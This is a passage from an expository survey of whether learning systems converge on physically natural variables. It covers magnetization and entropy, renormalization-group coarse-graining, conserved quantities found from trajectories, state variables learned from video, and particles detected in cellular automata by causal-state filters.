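Hu and colleagues also tried a model in which the largest source of variation is not the order that emerges. Each spin is +1, −1 or 0, and two non-zero neighbours raise the energy, whatever their signs. As the grid cools, patches of a checkerboard form in which non-zero spins alternate with zeros. The raw spins gave no dominant component, because the random signs cancel. Squaring every spin produced one, but it was the overall share of non-zero spins, which falls from two-thirds to below a half on cooling. The checkerboard was the second component because it accounts for less of the variation.

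Vortices are even harder to find. In the two-dimensional XY model, each spin is an arrow that can point in any direction in the plane. A *vortex* is a small square of four sites around which the arrows turn through a full circle, and an antivortex turns the other way. Vortices and antivortices stay in pairs in the cold phase, and the pairs separate near T = 0.89. Given the arrows, the analysis found their overall direction but missed the vortices, which no weighted sum of arrow components can express. Hu and colleagues then computed the vortices and antivortices and supplied them as input, coded +1 and −1. This also failed, because the two cancel. A dominant component appeared only when they dropped the signs, and even then the plot looked more like a gradual change than a phase transition.

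Linear methods can't find anything in lattice gauge models. The simplest of these models puts a spin on each link of a grid, and the energy depends only on the product of the four spins around each small square. Reversing the spins on all the links that meet at one site leaves every such product unchanged, because each square there contains two of those links. For any two different links, at least one site touches the first but not the second, and reversing the spins at that site changes the sign of the pair's product without changing the energy. The pair's average product is therefore exactly zero at every temperature, so all directions in the data have the same variance, even though the three-dimensional version has a phase transition.

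To detect that transition you need *Wilson loops*, products of the spins around large closed loops. In 2016 Wang listed them among the concepts that machine learning had yet to learn. The abstract of a 2020 talk, *Unsupervised machine learning of topological phase transitions*, attributes the difficulty of learning topological phases to their non-local nature. It describes a method, published in 2019, that learns topological invariants (roughly, whole-number properties that small local changes can't alter) from raw, unlabelled data.

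Researchers still often help the learner by choosing its inputs. *Deep Learning of Phase Transitions for Bilinear-Biquadratic Spin-1 Chains from Correlation Aspects* (2026) studies a chain of quantum magnets. Its autoencoders receive tables of four kinds of correlation that physicists already consider informative, and the phases emerge without labels. Of 100 independently trained networks, a majority organised their latent variables in the same way. *From Classical to Quantum* (2026) extends variational autoencoders to three-dimensional and quantum magnets and reports quantum critical points to within 2%.

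### Choosing the variable that matters far away

A different method uses distance as the criterion. It comes from the *renormalization group*, a technique in which physicists repeatedly coarse-grain a system and track how its behaviour changes with scale. For the Ising model, the standard step replaces each 2 × 2 block of spins with one spin, set by majority vote. Someone has to know that this is the right rule, and for other systems the right rule can be hard to identify.

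Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, automated it. They divided the grid into a small patch V, a buffer zone around it, and the environment E beyond the buffer. The new variable H is a function of V, possibly with some randomness, and the best H is the one that maximises

I(H ; E),

the mutual information between H and the environment. The buffer excludes correlations that reach only the immediate surroundings. In practice, two networks first learn the probabilities of the patch and its environment from samples, and a third adjusts H to raise an estimate of the mutual information.

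This is nearly the same as Wentworth's information at a distance. His singular values measured how many variables it takes to summarize a neighbourhood, whereas Koch-Janusz and Ringel fixed the number in advance and asked which variables were best.

For a 2 × 2 Ising patch and one new variable, the network weighted all four spins equally, which reproduces the majority vote. The experimenters then repeated the step up to four times on a 128 × 128 grid. With each step, grids that started below the critical temperature T_c became effectively colder and grids that started above it became effectively hotter, which located T_c to within 1%.

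Their second system, the dimer model, was less obvious. In it, dominoes cover a grid so that each site belongs to exactly one domino. Theory shows that the large-scale variables are patterns of domino placement that behave like electric fields, and the network found these patterns without being given the theory. The experimenters also added pairs of spins that were strongly coupled within each pair but to nothing else. These pairs form a conspicuous local pattern with no distant effects, and the network gave them zero weight.

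Networks of the same type, trained in the usual way to model the dimer data as a whole, learned entirely different variables. This matters for the convergence claim because only the training goal differed. Training a network to reproduce every detail of a patch does not particularly favour the details that matter outside it.

A block's mean doesn't always carry the most information about distant spins, either. In a one-dimensional chain, a block can affect its surroundings only through its two ends. Koch-Janusz and Ringel calculated that a single end spin carries about twice as much information about the environment as a vote between both ends, and that the mean of a long block carries almost none.

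Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, explained why the method picks out the variables that physicists care about. They put a price on memory by minimising

I(V ; H) − β I(H ; E),

where β sets how much a bit about the environment is worth compared with a bit of storage. At low β, the best H stores nothing. At a definite threshold it begins to follow one feature of the patch, and at higher thresholds it adds others. Gordon and colleagues proved that, when the buffer is wide, the first feature is the one whose correlations fade most slowly with distance. For the Ising model at T_c, this is the magnetization. When the distance between two spins grows a hundredfold, their correlation falls only by a factor of about 3, while the correlation between local energies falls by a factor of 10,000. A numerical check agreed closely,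 on a cylinder only three sites around.

This gives a much better reason to call magnetization natural than its large variance does. The proof applies to systems that a field theory describes. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) considers the method well suited to homogeneous spatial systems, which excludes most of the everyday world. It also points to related methods that look for features with long-lasting correlations in systems that change over time.

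Newer methods pursue the same goal in other ways. *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* (2025) splits each cell of a simulated field into one variable to keep and three to discard, and makes the discarded ones share as little information as possible, which is equivalent to maximising the information the kept variable shares with its surroundings. *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (2026) is stricter, requiring a coarse-graining step to preserve all of the mutual information between a region and the rest of the system. In a classical system, this amounts to mediation, meaning that the region and the rest are independent given the summary.

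### Thirteen parameters, two of which survive

Coarse-graining also simplifies the rules of a system. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) studies an Ising model with 13 parameters, which set an external magnetic field and the couplings between various nearby spins. To find how precisely an observer could infer these parameters from the spins, the paper uses the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how much the probabilities of the observations change when the parameters change slightly. Each eigenvalue of the matrix corresponds to a combination of parameters, and a larger eigenvalue means the combination is easier to measure. If one eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than another, the observer needs 100 times as much data to measure its combination equally well.

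Machta and colleagues simulated a 64 × 64 grid at its critical point. They first let the observer see every spin, then half of them in a checkerboard pattern, then a quarter, and so on. Two parameter combinations, the distance of the temperature from T_c and the strength of the external field, stayed almost as easy to measure as before, while the eigenvalues for the others shrank with every step. The same happened in a model of particles that hop along a line, where seven parameters set the chances of the different hops. After one hop, all seven are equally measurable, but after many hops the observer can learn little beyond the rate at which particles appear, their average drift and how fast they spread out.

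This study had no trained learner, but its result applies to any learner that sees only coarse data. Such learners should agree to some extent about the rules because there is little else for them to find. The two surviving parameters correspond to two macrovariables, since the external field acts on the magnetization and the temperature acts on the energy.

### Magnetization first, energy later

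In *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) trained networks to reproduce each pixel, coded as 0 or 1, of 16 × 16 Ising grids at temperatures near T_c. During training, they separately measured how well the outputs matched the inputs in both macrovariables, magnetization and energy. They ran 972 training runs, varying the depth and width of the networks, the number of latent variables (1, 8 or 64), the learning rate, the batch size and the random seeds.

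The mean squared error dropped quickly at first and then fell in stages. It plateaued at about 0.25, which a network gets by outputting 0.5 everywhere, and then at about 0.1, which it gets by outputting a uniform grey equal to each sample's mean. The error of that grey output is (1 − M²)/4 for a sample with magnetization M. At the second plateau, the networks had therefore learned magnetization and almost nothing else. Energy came later because it depends on the boundaries between up and down regions, which a uniform grey output doesn't have. Even at the end, a typical network with eight latent variables produced energies between −512 and −350, while the inputs' energies ranged from −512 to 0.

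Many of the shallower networks captured magnetization less well as they got better at capturing finer detail. Weinmann and Klopotek also checked whether samples with similar magnetization lay close together in the latent space. In the run they examined most closely, this ordering was strong between roughly steps 100 and 1,000 and then weakened. Probing this network at step 500 would therefore have revealed a much clearer representation of magnetization than probing it after training. Energy never seemed to get its own latent dimension. The trade-off between magnetization and finer detail mostly disappeared with more latent variables, so the two were probably competing for limited latent space.

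The deepest networks, with 16 layers on either side of the latent variables, usually learned neither quantity at moderate or fast learning rates. At the fast rate they produced the same output for every input, although a simple average of the 256 pixels would have done better. These failures are weak evidence against convergence, because the stuck networks had not found a rival abstraction, and Weinmann and Klopotek had left out normalisation and skip connections, which engineers routinely use to make deep networks trainable. Network design had a subtler effect in *Uncovering Magnetic Phases with Synthetic Data and Physics-Informed Training* (2025), where an autoencoder reconstructed mostly-up grids much more accurately than mostly-down ones, although the two are physically equivalent, because its activation functions favour positive outputs.

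The partial loss of magnetization is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it happened in networks that were still getting better at their task. But that task was to reproduce pixels, and a pixel on the boundary of a small cluster counts as much as any other. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's criterion would have excluded most of that detail.

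## Mechanical systems and gases: conserved quantities and state variables

In a magnet, information matters "far away" if it helps predict distant spins. In a gas, "far away" can also mean far in the future. Wentworth's example is a frictionless billiard table with perfectly elastic balls, which represent molecules bouncing in a box.

### What survives in a box of bouncing balls

Suppose balls 5 cm wide stand in a row, 50 cm apart, and a player shoots the first one along the row with a tiny error in the angle. It hits the second ball off-centre by 50 cm times the error in radians. The second ball's direction depends on that offset divided by the 5 cm width, so its error is roughly ten times as large. An initial error of a billionth of a radian grows to about a radian in nine collisions, after which the balls' directions can't be predicted.

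An error in the total energy doesn't grow, because elastic collisions leave the total unchanged. The number of balls and the size of the table stay constant too. For a gas of single atoms, such as helium, these three quantities determine the other variables in the gas law. With energy E, N atoms, volume V and Boltzmann's constant k,

temperature = 2E / 3Nk and pressure = 2E / 3V.

This is why the example suggested that conserved quantities are natural abstractions. For anyone who measures the gas with slightly imperfect instruments, only these quantities help predict its state an hour later. Very different learners should therefore end up with energy, particle number and volume, or an equivalent set such as temperature, pressure and volume. The Telephone Theorem later extended this reasoning from moments in time to any chain of intermediaries.

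The laws of motion are reversible, so no information disappears, but the information an early measurement gives about the later state ends up in decimal places that nobody can measure. This doesn't seem to require a huge number of particles. In *Thermodynamic state variables from a minimal set of quantum constituents*, Holm, Weber and colleagues (2026) derived pressure, entropy and temperature from the chaotic energy levels of one or two quantum particles.

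Like the Telephone Theorem, the argument doesn't limit how long the summary can be, and a summary that dropped only ten million of 10²³ variables would be useless. Wentworth also accepts that physical chaos doesn't explain some human concepts, such as whether a document is accurate.

Many mechanical systems aren't chaotic. When a mass bounces on an ideal spring, its energy is conserved and a small timing error never grows, so you can predict both its energy and its position far into the future.

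### Counting conserved quantities from a trajectory

The state of a mechanical system with N variables is a point in an N-dimensional space, and the point traces out a path as the system moves. Each conserved quantity confines the path to a surface with one dimension fewer. If the path eventually fills a surface of dimension *s*, then

number of conserved quantities = N − s.

Liu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Poincaré*, turned this into a method that needs only the trajectory.

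For a mass on a spring, the state is the position *x* and the velocity *v*, so N = 2. In suitable units, x = A cos t and v = −A sin t, which gives x² + v² = A². The path is a circle, a one-dimensional curve, so there is 2 − 1 = 1 conserved quantity, the energy (x² + v²)/2.

A planet orbiting a star in a plane has two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates, so N = 4. It returns to the same state after each lap of its ellipse, so the path is again a closed curve and there are 4 − 1 = 3 conserved quantities. The energy E sets the size of the ellipse, whose longer radius is −1/(2E) in suitable units. The angular momentum L then sets how stretched the ellipse is, with eccentricity √(1 + 2EL²). For example, an orbit with E = −0.5 and L = 0.8 has a longer radius of 1 and an eccentricity of 0.6. The third conserved quantity is the direction of the long axis, which leaves the planet's place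 along the ellipse as the only thing that changes.

Liu and Tegmark measure the dimension of an unfamiliar surface by adding random noise to points on the trajectory and training a neural network to pull the noisy points back. The network can undo movement away from the surface but not movement along it. On a circle of radius 1, noise of size 0.1 leaves the returned points with a spread of about 0.1 along the circle but only about 0.005 across it. Principal component analysis of the returned points shows how many directions have almost no spread, which is the number of conserved quantities. The noise has to be larger than the measurement error but small enough that the surface is nearly flat over that distance.

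The method found the correct number of conserved quantities in all five test systems: one for the spring, three for the planet, one each for a double pendulum and a charged particle in a magnetic trap, and six for three bodies under gravity. Simpler learners did worse. Principal component analysis, which easily found magnetization, fails even on a circle when applied to the whole trajectory, because the points vary equally in two directions. Across the five systems, it found only the four linear conservation laws, all concerning the centre of mass of the three bodies. An autoencoder got every count right, but only after Liu and Tegmark tuned its error threshold by hand.

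Counting conserved quantities doesn't identify them, so Liu and Tegmark used a separate program to search for their formulas. It found 10 of the 13 on their list, missing the direction of the planet's ellipse, the energy of the three bodies and the energy of the double pendulum at large swings. The search also needed an arbitrary convention, because if E is constant, so is every function of E, such as E². *AI Poincaré 2.0* (2022), which starts from a system's equations, addresses the related problem of double counting by requiring the quantities to be functionally independent, so that E and E² don't count as two laws.

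Constancy alone doesn't make a quantity useful, either. Liu and Tegmark point out that if the state is a greyscale video, a pixel that stays black is a conserved quantity. Their approximate conservation laws are more like everyday abstractions. When two of the three bodies form a tight pair, the pair's own energy and angular momentum stay almost constant, so the count of conserved quantities rises by two until the third body's pull disturbs them.

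### Comparing whole trajectories

Lu, Dangovski and Soljačić (2022), in *Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning*, look for conserved quantities by comparing many trajectories. They treat each trajectory as a cloud of points and measure the optimal transport distance between clouds, which is the least effort needed to move one onto the other. A diffusion map then arranges the trajectories so that similar ones lie close together. Trajectories can differ in shape only if their conserved quantities differ, so the coordinates of this arrangement should be the conserved quantities.

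For the mass on a spring, the clouds are concentric circles. The shortest way to move one circle onto another is to push every point straight outwards or inwards, so the distance between two circles is the difference between their radii. The trajectories therefore line up in order of radius, which is also their order of energy. In a simulated pendulum, the rank correlation between the learned coordinate and the energy was 0.9997, and still 0.9978 after Lu and colleagues added heavy noise.

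With 400 planetary orbits, the method found three quantities. The first two coordinates combined energy and orientation, which a physicist would list separately, into an arrow whose length was the ellipse's longer radius and whose direction was that of the long axis. Angular momentum appeared only in the sixth coordinate, after three that repeated information from the arrow. Lu and colleagues explain that the distance measure determines which quantity is most prominent, and that no measure is canonical.

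Lu and colleagues also tested their method on the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water and has infinitely many conserved quantities. They gave the method only the height of the water and the difference in height between neighbouring points. Exactly three conserved quantities remain under this restriction, and the method recovered all three.

Both methods ignore the order of the points in time, which leaves the conserved quantities as the main thing to find. The experimenters therefore removed information that, in the gas, is lost through chaos. Success on springs and planets shows that a learner can extract conserved quantities, but it doesn't show that a learner must single them out to predict those systems.

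### State variables from video

A learner needs a system's full state to predict it exactly. A pendulum's state consists of its angle θ and its angular velocity ω. A learner that returns θ and θ² has the right number of variables but has lost the velocity. One that returns θ + ω and θ − ω has the full state up to a change of coordinates, since θ and ω can be recovered by simple arithmetic. A learner that returns θ and ω themselves goes further, because it has also chosen the coordinates people use.

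Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tried to recover state variables from video of nine systems. They simulated four of them: a circling disc, a chemical spiral wave, a single pendulum and a double pendulum with a spring for its upper arm. For the other five, they used real footage of a rigid double pendulum, a "swing stick" desk toy, an inflatable air dancer, a lava lamp and a fire.

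Each frame contains 49,152 numbers but doesn't show velocity, so the network received two consecutive frames and predicted the next two. Chen and colleagues then estimated the dimension of the network's internal activity by counting neighbouring points. When you double the search radius around a point, the number of neighbours doubles on a curve, quadruples on a surface and grows sixteenfold in four dimensions. They trained a second network to compress the activity into as many variables as the estimated dimension.

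Chen and colleagues knew the correct number of state variables for six systems. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) later compared their method with a new one on three kinds of pendulum.

| System | Known number | Chen and colleagues | Their method in the 2024 comparison | New method of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling disc | 2 | 2.19 | – | – |
| Spiral wave | 2 | 2.16 | – | – |
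| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 4.89 | – | – |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 4.46 | 6.00 |

Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. This gives the right number of state variables in all six cases, but ordinary rounding would have given five for each of the three harder systems. The pairing came from the experimenters' knowledge of mechanics, not from the learner. Even when rounded this way, the 2024 estimate of 4.46 for the elastic pendulum would give four instead of six. The original method therefore gets the number roughly right, and the newer one does much better.

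The variables were harder to interpret. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), two of the double pendulum's four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. When they restarted the program, it returned the same number of variables but different ones each time.

This need not count against convergence. If two runs both capture the full state, each set of variables can be calculated from the other, and the runs differ only in their coordinates. The evidence that they captured it is incomplete. Chen and colleagues trained another network to predict the familiar quantities from the four learned variables, and its errors were about 10° for each arm. That was better than the 17° to 46° they got from the same number of principal components, but the learned variables may still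 have lost some detail.

Researchers can also overestimate how many sets of variables are equivalent. Kinetic and potential energy, which Chen and colleagues suggest as an alternative description of a single pendulum, don't determine its state, because a pendulum on the left swinging right has the same two energies as its mirror image.

Some of the strangeness arose because nothing in the original method favoured smooth variables. In the 2024 comparison, that method's variables jumped abruptly during a video, whereas the new method required continuity over time and found variables that resembled those humans use. For the single pendulum, one of them closely tracked the angle. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) similarly found disorganised variables without such constraints and coherent ones with them. Continuity is a mild requirement, since physical states change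 continuously, but the experimenters imposed it.

Training on a wider range of systems also appears to help separate runs agree. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025) trained networks on standard mechanics problems from many random starting points. The networks could use either of two textbook descriptions of motion, the Hamiltonian, which uses positions and momenta, or the Lagrangian, which uses positions and velocities. As the training data covered more systems, the networks tended to converge on the same theory, though they sometimes split into groups with different ones. The random starting point strongly affected which theories rose and fell during training. On less standard problems, only the Lagrangian description remained accurate. These results are better evidence of convergence than a single run, although all the networks shared a design made with those two theories in mind.

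### SciNet and the choices that produced familiar variables

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) obtained variables that physicists would recognise. The first part of their network, SciNet, compresses observations into a few numbers, called the bottleneck. The second part takes these numbers and a question, such as where a particle will be at a given time, and must produce the answer. The bottleneck therefore only needs to keep the information required to answer the questions.

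In one test, SciNet took 50 positions of a damped pendulum as input and predicted later ones with an error below 2% of the starting amplitude. Of its three bottleneck variables, one varied almost linearly with the damping, another varied almost linearly with the spring constant, and the third stayed nearly constant. SciNet thus found the right number of variables, with the right content and coordinates. But Iten and colleagues had varied damping and spring constant independently in the training data and rewarded the network for keeping its variables independent. They acknowledge that separating parameters that are correlated in the data would require further criteria.

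In another test, a free particle hits a particle that rotates on a rod. SciNet received data on both particles before the collision and on the free one afterwards, and had to predict where the rotating one would go. Its single bottleneck variable stored the total angular momentum. With masses and rod length equal to 1, this is J = ω − v, where ω is the rotation speed and v is the free particle's sideways velocity. After the collision, the new rotation speed is J + v′, where v′ is the free particle's new sideways velocity, which is given in the question. So J is the only information from before the collision that the prediction requires, and one variable has no room for more. The result fits the idea of information at a distance very well, but the experimenters chose both the question and the size of the bottleneck.

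In the best-known test, Iten and colleagues trained SciNet to predict the simulated angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, week by week. SciNet learned to store combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Iten and colleagues had allowed its internal variables to change only by a constant amount at each step. On circular orbits, Earth moves about 6.9° around the Sun every week and Mars about 3.7°, so the Sun-centred angles follow this rule. The angle of Mars as seen from Earth doesn't, because Mars appears to speed up, slow down and sometimes reverse. Sums and differences of steadily advancing angles also change steadily, so the rule didn't require SciNet to store each planet's angle separately. Researchers later trained transformers on planetary orbits without imposing this rule.

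Iten and colleagues acknowledge the role of these choices and state that what makes a representation good isn't a property of the physical system. This is in tension with the strongest reading of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Their results are still compatible with a weaker reading, that simple, general preferences such as independence and steady change may be enough to lead learners to the coordinates humans use.

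### Thermodynamic variables from particles

In *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics*, Kuroyanagi and Yuge (2025) simulated a gas of 500 to 2,000 particles in an insulated two-dimensional container. A piston repeatedly squeezed the gas to half its area and let it expand again. A network received two very short videos from the same run and predicted which came later. It reduced each video to a single number, then compared the two numbers. On new runs, it was right 95% of the time.

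In this task, entropy reveals the order of the videos, but area and energy do not, because both rise and fall with the piston. The entropy of a dilute two-dimensional gas with a fixed number of particles depends on area times temperature. When the piston halves the area very slowly, the temperature doubles and the product stays the same. A faster piston heats the gas slightly more, so the product increases a little with each cycle.

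Kuroyanagi and Yuge checked whether the network's number behaved like entropy by testing it against a standard set of axioms for thermodynamics. Runs with different particle positions but the same energy, area and particle number gave almost identical values (R² = 0.995). Splitting the gas in two with a wall also made little difference. When they masked part of both images, the network kept the same ordering in 94% of cases. One axiom, that if A is below B and B is below C then A is below C, holds automatically for any comparison of single numbers.

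This comes close to the convergence experiment that Wentworth proposed. The learner saw only particles and found a derived variable that depends on exactly the quantities that chaotic motion preserves. Still, the experimenters chose a task that calls for a quantity that only increases, and gave the network one number to express it. Any increasing function of entropy would put the videos in the same order. The experimenters also used only one network design, so the experiment can't show that different learners agree.

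*Blind Thermodynamic Ontology Discovery from Anonymous Experiments* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) asks how precisely an observer could in principle identify thermodynamic variables. The observer starts from large-scale measurements instead of particles, but each sensor reports an unknown mixture of quantities. Passive observation can't separate these mixtures, so the observer has to intervene, for example by doubling the system. Suppose a sensor reports 3 × volume + 2 × pressure. At volume 10 and pressure 5, it reads 40. Two copies of the system together have volume 20 but still pressure 5, so the sensor reads 70. The increase of 30 is the volume part of the original reading, and the remaining 10 is the pressure part.

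Other interventions put systems in contact, take them around closed loops and connect them to reservoirs. Zhang and Xu prove that even with all of these, the observer can still replace energy and volume with linear combinations of them, as long as pressure and temperature change to match, and can still choose the unit of temperature. So even a perfect observer could recover these variables only up to a change of coordinates. The remaining freedom is small, partly because Zhang and Xu assume that the sensors mix the quantities linearly. In simulations of a fluid and a magnet, the method succeeded for all 100 random sensor mixtures in ordinary states. Near a phase transition, it succeeded for 89 of them with the fluid and 99 with the magnet.

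All these thermodynamic descriptions apply to a gas that has reached equilibrium. Two boxes can have the same energy, particle number and volume even if one has its gas spread evenly and the other has all its gas in the left half. The pressure on their right-hand walls will differ until the second gas spreads out, so until then the three variables are not enough to predict it. *Discovering Hidden Predictive States in Kinetic Transport* (2026) turns this into a general test of a proposed summary of the gas's state. The experimenter prepares microstates that agree on every variable in the summary and lets them evolve. If their observable futures differ, no deterministic rule based on the summary alone can predict them all exactly, and the learner has to keep at least one more variable.

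## Cellular automata: detecting domains, particles and gliders

Magnetization and energy are single numbers with known formulas, but the high-level variables of a cellular automaton are more like everyday objects, which have positions, move and collide. People found many of them by looking at pictures of the simulation, which makes them noticed variables. The tests in this section check whether a program given only the raw cells picks out the same objects.

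An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a table of eight outputs defines the whole world:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

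00110110 is binary for 54, so this is rule 54, one of 256 such rules. Here are five successive rows from a starting row made of two repeating patterns. The spaces are only for readability, and the patterns continue on both sides.

```
0001 0001 0001 0111 0111 0111
1011 1011 1011 1000 1000 1000
0100 0100 0100 0101 1101 1101
1110 1110 1110 1110 0010 0010
0001 0001 0001 0001 0111 0111
```

Each half is a *domain*, a region with a regular pattern, which here repeats every four cells and every four steps. The boundary between the halves is a *particle*. It comes after the 12th cell in the top row and after the 16th in the bottom row, so it moves one cell to the right per step. It isn't in the rule table, and it is hard to see without the spaces.

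The Game of Life works the same way in two dimensions. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A glider crosses the empty grid much as the particle crosses its domain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used such patterns to argue that whatever helps people predict efficiently is in some sense real.

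### Exact definitions of domains and particles

In the 1990s, James Hanson and James Crutchfield defined domains and particles exactly. *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* (Rupe and Crutchfield, 2018) summarises their definitions. A domain is a set of rows that the rule maps onto itself after a fixed number of steps, and that stays the same when every row shifts sideways by a fixed number of cells. Under rule 54, for example, rows that repeat 0001 become rows that repeat 1110, which repeat 0001 again one step later. To find a domain, a program generates a candidate pattern, applies the rule to the whole set of matching rows at once, and checks whether the original set recurs. Another program then scans the simulation and marks every cell that doesn't fit a domain. The marked cells make up the particles and their collisions.

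Hanson and Crutchfield catalogued four kinds of particle for rule 54. The one in the rows above is γ⁺, and γ⁻ is its mirror image. The other two, α and β, are larger and easier to see. When γ⁺ and γ⁻ collide, they form β.

The method also finds domains that look like noise, such as the one in rule 18, which outputs 1 only for the patterns 100 and 001. In this domain, every second cell is fixed at 0 and the cells in between are free to be 0 or 1. A cell between two free cells becomes 1 if exactly one of them is 1, while a cell between two fixed zeros becomes 0, so the free and fixed positions swap at each step. Two successive 1s in the domain always have an odd number of 0s between them, and a particle is a place where that number is even. Particles wander at random and annihilate in pairs when they meet.

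Hanson and Crutchfield's method requires the automaton's rule and is very hard to carry out in more than one dimension. Its results can therefore serve as an answer key for one-dimensional automata, to compare with what a learner finds from the cells alone.

### Causal states and light cones

We can compare futures to build a correct summary as well as to detect a faulty summary of a gas. *Computational mechanics*, a theory that Crutchfield and others developed, sorts pasts into groups called *causal states*. Two pasts belong to the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities for all possible futures.

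Suppose you read a row of rule 18's domain from left to right, and the free cells are fair coin flips. After reading 01 or 010001, you know the next cell must be 0. After 10 or 1000, the next cell is a coin flip. Every past that contains a 1 falls into one of these two groups. These groups are the two causal states, "a zero comes next" and "a coin flip comes next", and nothing else about the past helps you predict.

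Causal states are the smallest summary of the past that loses no predictive information. *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues, 2005) explains that any other summary that is equally small and predictive only relabels them. Two learners that predict the same data perfectly and store as little as possible must therefore store the same variable, which makes the convergence claim precise. Other researchers have looked inside transformers for the closely related belief states. In the terms of natural latents, causal states satisfy mediation because past and future are independent given the causal state. They may fail redundancy because the future alone doesn't always reveal which state the system was in.

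An automaton's entire row has too many possible pasts to work with, since a row of 64 cells has about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible values at a single step. We therefore predict locally. A cell's *past light cone* contains the cell itself and the earlier cells that could have affected it, and its *future light cone* contains the later cells that it could affect. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so a past cone three steps deep has 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 cells and the future cone has 3 + 5 + 7 = 15. A *local causal state* is a group of past cones that give the same probabilities for the future cone.

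Shalizi and colleagues estimate these states as follows:

1. Run the automaton from a random row, and record the past and future cones of every cell at every step, up to a fixed depth.
2. For each distinct past cone, count how often each future cone followed it.
3. Put the past cones in random order and start a group with the first.
4. Compare the next cone's counts with each existing group by a chi-squared test at the 5% level. Add it to the first group from which it doesn't differ significantly, or start a new group if there is none. Repeat until every cone has a group.
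5. Label each cell in the history with the group of its past cone.

With enough data, the groups converge on the true local causal states. The procedure has no access to the rule, so it is a learner in the same sense as the principal component analysis that found magnetization.

The labels alone don't identify which cells belong to an object. Shalizi and colleagues score each cell by −log₂ of the frequency of its state, and call the score local statistical complexity. A state that covers half the cells scores 1 bit and one that covers a thousandth of them scores about 10, so particles, which are rare, stand out. Rupe and Crutchfield instead look for regions where the labels repeat regularly in space and time, and call them domains. Anything outside the domains counts as an object, which they call a *coherent structure*, if it occupies a small region and persists from step to step.

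### How well the automatic methods did

Shalizi and colleagues tested their filter on rules 54, 110, 22 and 146. For rules 54 and 110, it showed the particles as dark against a pale background, including rule 54's inconspicuous γ particles. Rule 110 is particularly demanding because its particles can carry out any computation. A filter built by hand for rule 54 would produce nonsense on rule 110, but the automatic filter worked on both without adjustment.

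A second filter measures sensitivity. It changes a few cells around a point, runs the automaton for about ten more steps, and measures how much the later history differs. This filter also picked out the particles of rules 54 and 110, but the two filters weighted the cells very differently. On rule 110, the correlation between their scores was only 0.014.

The disagreement was clearest for a two-dimensional automaton with four colours, in which rotating spiral waves take over the grid. Complexity was highest at the walls between spirals, then at the spirals' cores, and lowest inside the domains. Sensitivity was highest at the cores and lowest at the walls, since the advancing waves soon erase any change made to a wall. Shalizi and colleagues also derived an order parameter and an energy for this system by hand, as a physicist would for a magnet. The energy ranked the features in the same order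 as complexity did. So the methods largely agree on which structures exist but rank their importance differently, because complexity measures how much information prediction requires, while sensitivity measures how much influence a structure has.

Shalizi and colleagues considered rule 22 chaotic, unlike rule 146, which has a similar-looking history but turned out to have domains. Crutchfield and Carl McTague later found a domain in rule 22 using Hanson and Crutchfield's approach. Rupe and Crutchfield showed that local causal states also reveal this domain, as a pattern of eight states that repeats every four cells and every four steps. They used past cones ten steps deep, while Shalizi and colleagues had used a depth of three. The earliest cells in a cone determine the rest, which limits the number of different past cones to 2⁷ = 128 at depth three and 2²¹, or about two million, at depth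 ten. Detecting hidden domains can therefore require far more data, because there can be many more past cones to sample.

Rupe and Crutchfield compared local causal states with the older definitions in more detail. For rule 54, the eight domain states matched Hanson and Crutchfield's domain exactly, and the methods largely agreed on all four particles. In the local causal states, β also appeared to be two γ particles bound together, which is not obvious from the raw cells. Rule 110's domain had 14 states that repeat every 14 cells and every 7 steps.

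Rule 18 was harder. On a pure domain, the method found the two expected states, one for fixed zeros and one for free cells. But in histories that started from random rows, many cells belonged to neither a domain state nor a particle. Rupe and Crutchfield could not yet explain this, and they needed an extra step to pick out the localised, persistent states. Some of the remaining mismatch arose because the answer key, Hanson and Crutchfield's older definition, allows a particle in rule 18 to widen by any number of cells in one step. This is faster than any influence can travel, and light cones can't describe such growth. When Rupe and Crutchfield added a speed limit to that definition, the two methods agreed well.

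This is good evidence that a learner can find, from the cells alone, the structures people have noticed and some they would probably miss. The exact agreement on domains is less independent than it looks, because Rupe and Crutchfield took the starting rows for the pure domains from the older method. Both methods define an object as a break in a regular background, which suits automata better than a scene such as a furnished room.

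Neither paper tests the method on gliders. The definition would fit them, but past cones are much larger in two dimensions. At depth three, the earliest layer is a 7 × 7 square with 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, possible patterns, although most would never appear in practice.

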